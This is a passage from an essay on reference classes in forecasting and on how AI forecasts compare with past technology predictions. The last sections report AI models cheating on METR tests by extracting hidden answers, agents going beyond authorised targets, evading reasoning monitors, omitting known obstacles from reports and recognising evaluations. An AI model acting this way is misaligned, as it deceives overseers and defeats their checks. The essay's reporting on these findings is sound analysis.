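The 5% in the first example was invented, but a real figure has to come from a class of similar past cases. Any forecast belongs to many classes, and the difficulty of choosing among them is called the reference class problem. The table shows three ways to classify the forecast that a fusion plant will supply a grid within twenty years.

| Class | Record | Base rate |
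|---|---|---|
| Uses of atomic energy that Goodman discussed in 1945 | four of eight arrived within twenty years | 50% |
| Technology forecasts more than ten years ahead, scored by Fye and colleagues | one in seven came true close to its date | 14% |
| Dated forecasts of controlled fusion or a working reactor by Bhabha, Rose, Post and Lockheed Martin | none of four came true on time | 0% |

All three classes are reasonable, because the forecast concerns a use of nuclear energy whose physics nobody doubts, looks a long way ahead, and is one more prediction about fusion. New evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the 50% to 75% and the 14% to 33%. No evidence could raise the 0%, so nobody should take that figure literally. If one fusion forecast in five came true, four misses in a row would still happen 41% of the time. The four misses also shared some causes, such as leaking plasma,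 so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated misses would be.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that each of the main theories of probability faces a version of the reference class problem. Many philosophers have treated it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as a frequency within a class. Calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't remove the problem, because we still have to decide which facts should shape the belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly concludes that the real difficulty is knowing which objective considerations should constrain our beliefs.

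*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A car insurer, for example, can group drivers by age, town or type of car and see which grouping best predicts next year's claims. Forecasters cannot run this test for fusion, which is a single programme, or for a new technology, which has no record of its own.

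The best reference classes are usually those defined by whatever made earlier cases succeed or fail. By that standard, the 50% for fusion looks too generous, because three of Goodman's four successes (ships, medicine and the treatment of materials) never had to compete with coal to sell electricity. Forecasters should choose a class before they know what estimate it will produce. Where the choice remains open, they should give the range of estimates and name the classes that produced it.

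### The same probability for a benefit and a danger

Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of arriving. Investing in it makes sense only if success would pay back more than ten times the stake, and everyone else can reasonably plan as though it will not arrive. But a 10% chance of a disaster calls for action. If the disaster would kill 1,000 people and a precaution would halve the risk, the precaution would save 50 lives on average, and it is worth taking if society would accept its cost to save 50 people.

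For very large disasters the threshold is much lower than 10%. Kent translated the collider limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ into 120 expected deaths. He notes that an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack is about the same, and few people worry about that. But he considers the same probability of everyone dying at once at least as bad as 120 certain deaths, because standard risk analysis assumes that people dislike gambles and because losing many lives at once is no less bad than losing the same number separately.

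A forecast of a benefit can still come true after seventy years of failure, because the benefit has to be achieved only once. When people create a danger continuously, they have to avoid disaster every year. Cappelen and colleagues think small risks from AI would build up over thousands of years. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand years is 63%.

The danger described in a reasonable warning usually doesn't happen. Sagan put the chance of lunar microbes at about 1%, which meant the quarantine would almost certainly turn out to be unnecessary. The table of cases in the previous section includes six fears that did not come true and that nobody had to avert. If each had deserved a probability of 10%, there would have been a 53% chance that none of the six came true. With twenty such warnings, the chance would still be 12%. Counting the warnings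 that didn't come true is therefore a poor way to judge the people who issue them, unless they said how likely the danger was and issued a great many warnings.

Past false alarms count against new alarms, as failed inventions count against new inventions, because they show how easily people can make an alarming argument about something harmless. But they change fewer decisions. If a record of past failures cuts a probability from 14% to 7%, an investor who needed 10% will withdraw, while a precaution that was worth taking at any probability above 0.1% is still worth taking.

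### Whether this justifies every alarm

One objection is that a large enough imagined disaster, however far-fetched, would justify any precaution. Kent considered a version of this, that risk limits as strict as his would stop many activities besides collider experiments, and replied that nobody had shown it. He thought more theory, and perhaps some careful preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have greatly lowered the upper bounds on RHIC's risk. He accepted that stricter rules would delay or prevent some interesting experiments, and that a policy would need rethinking if it couldn't be applied consistently.

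The more burdensome a precaution is, the stronger the case for it needs to be. Asking laboratories to handle polywater carefully imposed almost no burden, and the pause in recombinant DNA research lasted months. A permanent ban on a whole field of research would need a far stronger case, because society would lose whatever the research would have produced. That loss may include lives, as when a vaccine is delayed. Kent concedes that collider physics might lead to discoveries of great benefit, which one could set against a small risk of catastrophe. But that would be an argument that the risk is worth taking, whereas the laboratories had told the public that it was negligible.

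The quality of the proposed mechanism also matters, because it determines the probability of harm. Anyone can say that a new technology might somehow destroy the world, so a warning with no mechanism has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change anyone's estimate. The same vague worry usually applies to holding the technology back. Ord and colleagues use this point to reject the claim that dropping a pencil might end the world, since not dropping it might too. Donahoe's warning about polywater was much better because it named a substance, a way for it to spread and an observation that seemed to fit, each of which could have been false. Chemists could therefore check it, and within months they had found the impurities that undermined it.

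That suggests spending money on tests first when a mechanism is specific and a test is cheap. The harder cases are those where a test would be dangerous or the technology does not exist yet. People then fall back on whatever they assumed at the start. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, notes that most debate about AI risk assumes humanity will survive and asks what could go wrong, while Cappelen and colleagues start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy us and ask what could prevent it. Both methods would give the same answer if the probabilities were accurate, but when they are guesses, anyone who hesitates to move far from the starting assumption will end up close to it.

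## Forecasts about AI set against this record

People who expect AI to transform or endanger the world usually make several forecasts at once. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three of them in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. The first is that AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at almost every mental task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity took decades. Williams notes that each forecast combines a direction with a speed, and he finds the speed easier to doubt. People who fear AI add that capable systems will tend to gather resources and resist interference, whatever their purpose.

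Some of these forecasts still depend on reasoning alone, as the forecast of atomic cars did in 1945. Others concern systems that people already use and pay for, so anyone can check those forecasts against measurements.

### The arguments on paper

Few informed people dispute that human-level AI is possible. Human brains already do everything it would have to do, so the laws of nature allow it. Williams, though sceptical overall, does not assume that human abilities depend on anything machines could never reproduce. Whether machines can go far beyond people is more contested. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

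The idea that AI research will speed itself up goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could design better machines. Progress would then keep accelerating only if better tools outpaced the growing difficulty of the research. Suppose the first doubling of AI's abilities takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the last. The doublings take 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on, and the total never exceeds 60 months, however many doublings there are. Physical limits would end such a series, but only after enormous gains. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the last because the easy ideas run out, the tenth takes more than five years.

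The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas get harder to find. One of his examples is that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Reasoning alone can't show whether AI will follow the same pattern.

The best-known argument that AI systems will seek power comes from Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a system can't reach its goal if it is switched off, so a capable system would have reason to gather resources and avoid interference whatever its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers can't choose the goal precisely, because training rewards behaviour and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training.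 They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that supply none.

This argument predicts disaster only if a system pursues goals persistently, its goals conflict with ours, and it is powerful enough to prevail. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the last condition. In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter, they write that people who fear AI often confuse what a system can do with the power it has, which depends on the environment people place it in. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* instead asks readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and see how much more plausible the claim becomes. AI might well help to design vaccines, but that has no bearing on whether any of the three conditions will hold.

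### Whether the old record applies

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the history of technologies that succeeded. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them, and they think each has its own speed limit. Electricity and the internet took decades to change the world, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. They call this the median outcome and give no probabilities. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said a capable system's effects on the economy will take decades because so many things have to go right first.

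This claim is about when AI will be used, and its date is late, so a better model doesn't contradict it. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example if AI research starts to improve itself. The critique *ai is not normal technology* attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wishing it were true, but that doesn't show the essay is wrong.

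Other sceptics point to failed forecasts, as Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, did in a 2022 post about how far to defer to Yudkowsky. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected Drexler's nanotechnology by about 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity. That forecast resembles his present one because both predict a fatal outcome from a technology that physics allows, though he was more willing then to give a date. The failed forecast is a reason to check his reasoning carefully, but a single miss from his youth is weak evidence against a different argument made decades later.

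Karnofsky paid to have the predictions of three science-fiction writers scored. In *the track record of futurists seems fine*, he reports that Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. He considers it unfair to compare these predictions with today's AI forecasts, which he says involve far more work, especially in weighing arguments against each other. In *futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu examined a larger group from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He concluded that their record was bad and that this counts against efforts to predict the long-run future in general.

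Both writers think the quality of the method matters, but they disagree about whether current methods are good enough. The forecasts of the nuclear bomber suggest that care makes a forecast easier to check but doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Lexington and Oak Ridge were both careful and only Lexington's figures held up.

*Futurism's Track Record* generalises from old predictions, though without a systematic survey, that futurists have been good at judging what would become feasible, too optimistic about dates, and poor at foreseeing social consequences. This fits the cases of nuclear power and fusion, where forecasters were right that the technology was possible but wrong about the dates. The pattern suggests discounting the dates in AI forecasts much more than the claim that the systems can be built.

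Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that some things about the future are easy to predict and others are hopelessly hard. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, but nobody can predict the path of each molecule. They consider the date of superintelligence hard to predict and its fatal outcome easy. Many people in 1945 would have considered the arrival of atomic cars easy to predict too. The ice analogy works less well for AI because ice in hot water melts whatever path its molecules take, while whether superintelligence is fatal depends on what people build and how they control it.

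Williams thinks the recent forecasting record favours the enthusiasts on what AI can do. In a 2022 tournament, a group of forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved this in July 2025. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters had overestimated progress, though its writer didn't think this called for much change in views. One can expect fast progress on tests and still expect human-level AI to come late, if the tests leave out much of what matters.

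### Task lengths and their limits

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of AI progress. Its staff time skilled people on software tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee traces the time horizon from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in 35 months, or a doubling every four to five months.

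Fusion's triple product also rose impressively, but no power station followed, partly because the measure left out tritium, materials and cost. Programmers were already paying for AI models that could manage only short tasks, whereas a tokamak 900 times short of ignition produced nothing that could be sold. Each step up the AI curve has therefore tested whether people would use the technology as well as whether it could be built.

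Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that computers have to score METR's tasks automatically, that the tasks involve no other people or agents, that few penalize mistakes, and that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample. Lee adds that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that succeeding half the time is a low bar. If failures came at a constant rate, a model that completed 16-hour tasks half the time would complete five-hour tasks 80% of the time, and would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real failures don't come at a constant rate, but this calculation shows how much the length of task a model can complete depends on the required reliability.

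In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The strongest evidence against extrapolating the curve comes from AI companies' data on how their own staff use AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam analyzed such data from OpenAI and Google. He found that the real tasks AI could complete were much shorter than METR's curve or the forecast AI 2027 would suggest. In OpenAI's data, the length of task that AI could complete at 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either projected. These figures depend on which tasks staff choose to hand over, and those choices may change as models improve. Anthropic has released less detailed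 data, so Naam could use very little of it.

These objections mainly weaken forecasts that extrapolate the curve to a date, and do little to show that the systems aren't improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Naam's data don't settle the engineering claim, but they are good evidence that an AI which can work unaided for a year is further off than the curve implies.

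### The grading of AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the detail made the scenario less likely to come true but gave people specific hypotheses to examine. The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, so its lead author then gave it about an even chance of being too early.

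In early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the predictions for 2025 with events, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
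| Leading company's lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

On the bug-fixing test, AI 2027 predicted a gain of 13 points from a starting score of 72%, but models gained 2.5. Averaged across categories, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want to dominate the score. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. For instance, computer-using assistants appeared but struggled to find users, as predicted.

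AI 2027 appeared 21 months before the start of 2027 and 33 months before the end of that year. At 65% of the predicted pace, those periods become 32 and 51 months, so the advance from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By then both men expected automated coding later than mid-2028, Kokotajlo in 2029 and Lifland in the early 2030s.

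If progress runs at 65% of the forecast pace, everything takes 54% longer than predicted, so the forecast fails the rule that allows a date to be wrong by 30% of the forecast's length. That is still a better record than fusion's. In the statements collected by Takeda and colleagues, the expected wait for a first plant shrank by only three months for each year that passed.

This grading is limited because Lifland and Kokotajlo marked their own work, the predictions cover less than a year, and the forecast's boldest claims hadn't come due. Outsiders have graded two earlier forecasts. *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, made 35 checkable predictions for 2022 to 2024, and *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) rated 19 of them totally correct. Two of the 19 predictions for the first two years were wrong, compared with five of the 16 for 2024, so accuracy fell as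 the forecast looked further ahead. *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, forecast human-level AI by 2027. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of its main predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade and one clearly wrong. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade.

### Research that speeds itself up

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

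Three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) partly superseded that claim. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying internal data and interviewing employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main conclusion, that Anthropic is improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the figure is 1.9. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with considerable uncertainty. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

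Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models, and that different methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Employees told METR in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Writing code 12 times as fast would not by itself make a company progress 12 times as fast.

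Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The collider reviews had a related weakness, since the laboratories chose the reviewers, but any physicist could repeat the calculation. Anthropic's public wording was more modest than METR thought the evidence justified, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, whereas promoters usually overstate their progress.

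METR's finding supports the claim that AI speeds up AI research. It is weaker evidence for runaway progress, which requires each doubling to keep arriving sooner than the last. A useful tool that everyone adopts once would also produce a faster year, followed by steady progress at the new pace. It will take several more measurements of the same kind to tell the two apart.

People have already drawn opposite conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. He also places the measured speed-up of 1.9 times several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which forecast that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The two figures measure different things, but they are similar enough to suggest that progress has caught up with the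 part of the AI 2027 forecast it trailed in 2025.

Narayanan had already objected to this kind of extrapolation in a reply to Anthropic's chart of how much research its models led. He argued that automating tasks isn't the same as automating a whole process, and that automating the process doesn't guarantee faster progress. He cited programming, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need programmers and the benefit to the software's users remains unclear. He expects people to keep doing the work that nobody can specify as a task, which would limit how fast the whole process can go. According to McCandlish's statement, METR also concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, although METR thought the pace could accelerate further by default.

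Narayanan's precedent is a good reason to doubt that more research labour produces proportionally more progress. But it is a weaker objection to METR's result, because METR measured improvement in the models themselves, not the amount of code people produced.

### Agents outside their limits

Some recent evidence also bears on the argument that capable systems will seek the means to achieve their goals. In its June tests, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some intermediate submissions, the model included exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests, a forbidden way to get information that would help it reach its goal.

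This cheating is a small-scale example of what the argument predicts, but it also has a simpler explanation. A model rewarded in training for high scores will learn tricks that raise them, even without any lasting goal or wish to preserve itself. METR noted that the wording of the instructions can also influence how often a model cheats. Such cheating therefore raises the probability that capable agents will overstep their limits much more than the probability that they will try to take control.

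Developers can reduce the problem, at least on a particular test. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test around one known failure, so the result applies mainly to failures of that type. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it reported that the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, as Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model was also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

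None of this has come near a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What could stall AI

Nobody has identified an obstacle to AI as firm as the weight of the radiation shield an atomic car would need, which anyone could calculate in advance. Most of the proposed obstacles are resource requirements that grow as AI becomes more capable, as heat loss grew in tokamaks.

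Computing power is one possible obstacle. If each further gain in ability needs several times as many chips and as much electricity as the last, progress slows when companies can no longer multiply their spending. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training computation to slow, which accounts for part of the year or so that they added to their forecast dates. METR was confident that a faster increase in computation had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It also saw no sign of serious obstacles in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

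Cost can also decide whether anyone uses a system that works. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a comparison of people and AI agents at speeding up the training of a small language model. People spent about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, on each 1% gain. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on the same problem, and the best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Agents were better value than people only on budgets up to $3,300 at most. Newer models may already have changed the result, and the comparison covers a single project that people had already improved 78 times.

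Unreliability is probably AI's closest counterpart to the reactor's shield, because having to check a model's work offsets some of the benefit of using it. When a person must check everything, the model saves almost nothing on tasks that take as long to check as to do. According to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wanted, and most of the feedback he saw was negative. However, models have become more reliable on tasks of any given length, whereas the shield got no lighter in twenty years of effort.

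The nuclear bomber lost to alternatives that kept improving. AI looks less likely to fail this way, because its main rival is human labour, which becomes more productive chiefly by using AI. Revenue also suggests that AI is less likely to fail. OpenAI took in slightly more in 2025 than AI 2027 had predicted, and forecasters surveyed that year had underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. AI at its present level of ability has already come into use as forecast, which atomic cars and aircraft never did. Sales to people who already work at computers are little evidence for the much larger claim that AI will transform the whole economy within a few years.

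Governments or companies could also stop AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, and that President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. Narayanan generally opposes drastic measures against AI, but he thinks regulating research in which AI improves itself without human involvement would be more suitable than limiting computing power. If such a rule worked, a forecast of runaway progress would fail as Crookes's forecast of a wheat famine did, and later readers would have trouble telling whether the danger had been real.

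### No counterpart to cosmic rays

Cosmic rays provided a natural test of the fears about colliders, but nature offers no comparable test of the fears about AI. Nature has produced intelligence, but only within narrow limits. Humans show that minds can arise from matter and can gain control over other species, which supports the claim that advanced AI is possible and, if anything, the fears about it. But there is no record of what happens when a species builds something more capable than itself.

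The night sky is the nearest thing to a record of whether civilisations build machines that expand without limit. If any had, some of the machines might be visible, but astronomers have seen none. That could be because other civilisations are extremely rare, or because none has built such machines. The selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom described also applies, since nobody would be observing from a planet that the machines had reached.

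Ordinary use of AI is an even weaker test. Hundreds of millions of people use these systems without disaster, which is good evidence about today's models, but it resembles the safe record of colliders that ran at energies too low to produce the feared particle. The danger, if it exists, begins at a level of ability that no system has reached, and a weak system may behave well partly because it cannot do otherwise. There is no natural upper limit to cite, so estimates of the risk depend on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Their criticism of precise figures is fair, but it applies equally to very low ones.

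People can still test the premises one at a time, as chemists did with polywater. Evaluators can check whether models pursue goals across long tasks, hide what they are doing, or resist correction. Testing was easier for the chemists, because impure water behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did, so good behaviour in a test is becoming weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.
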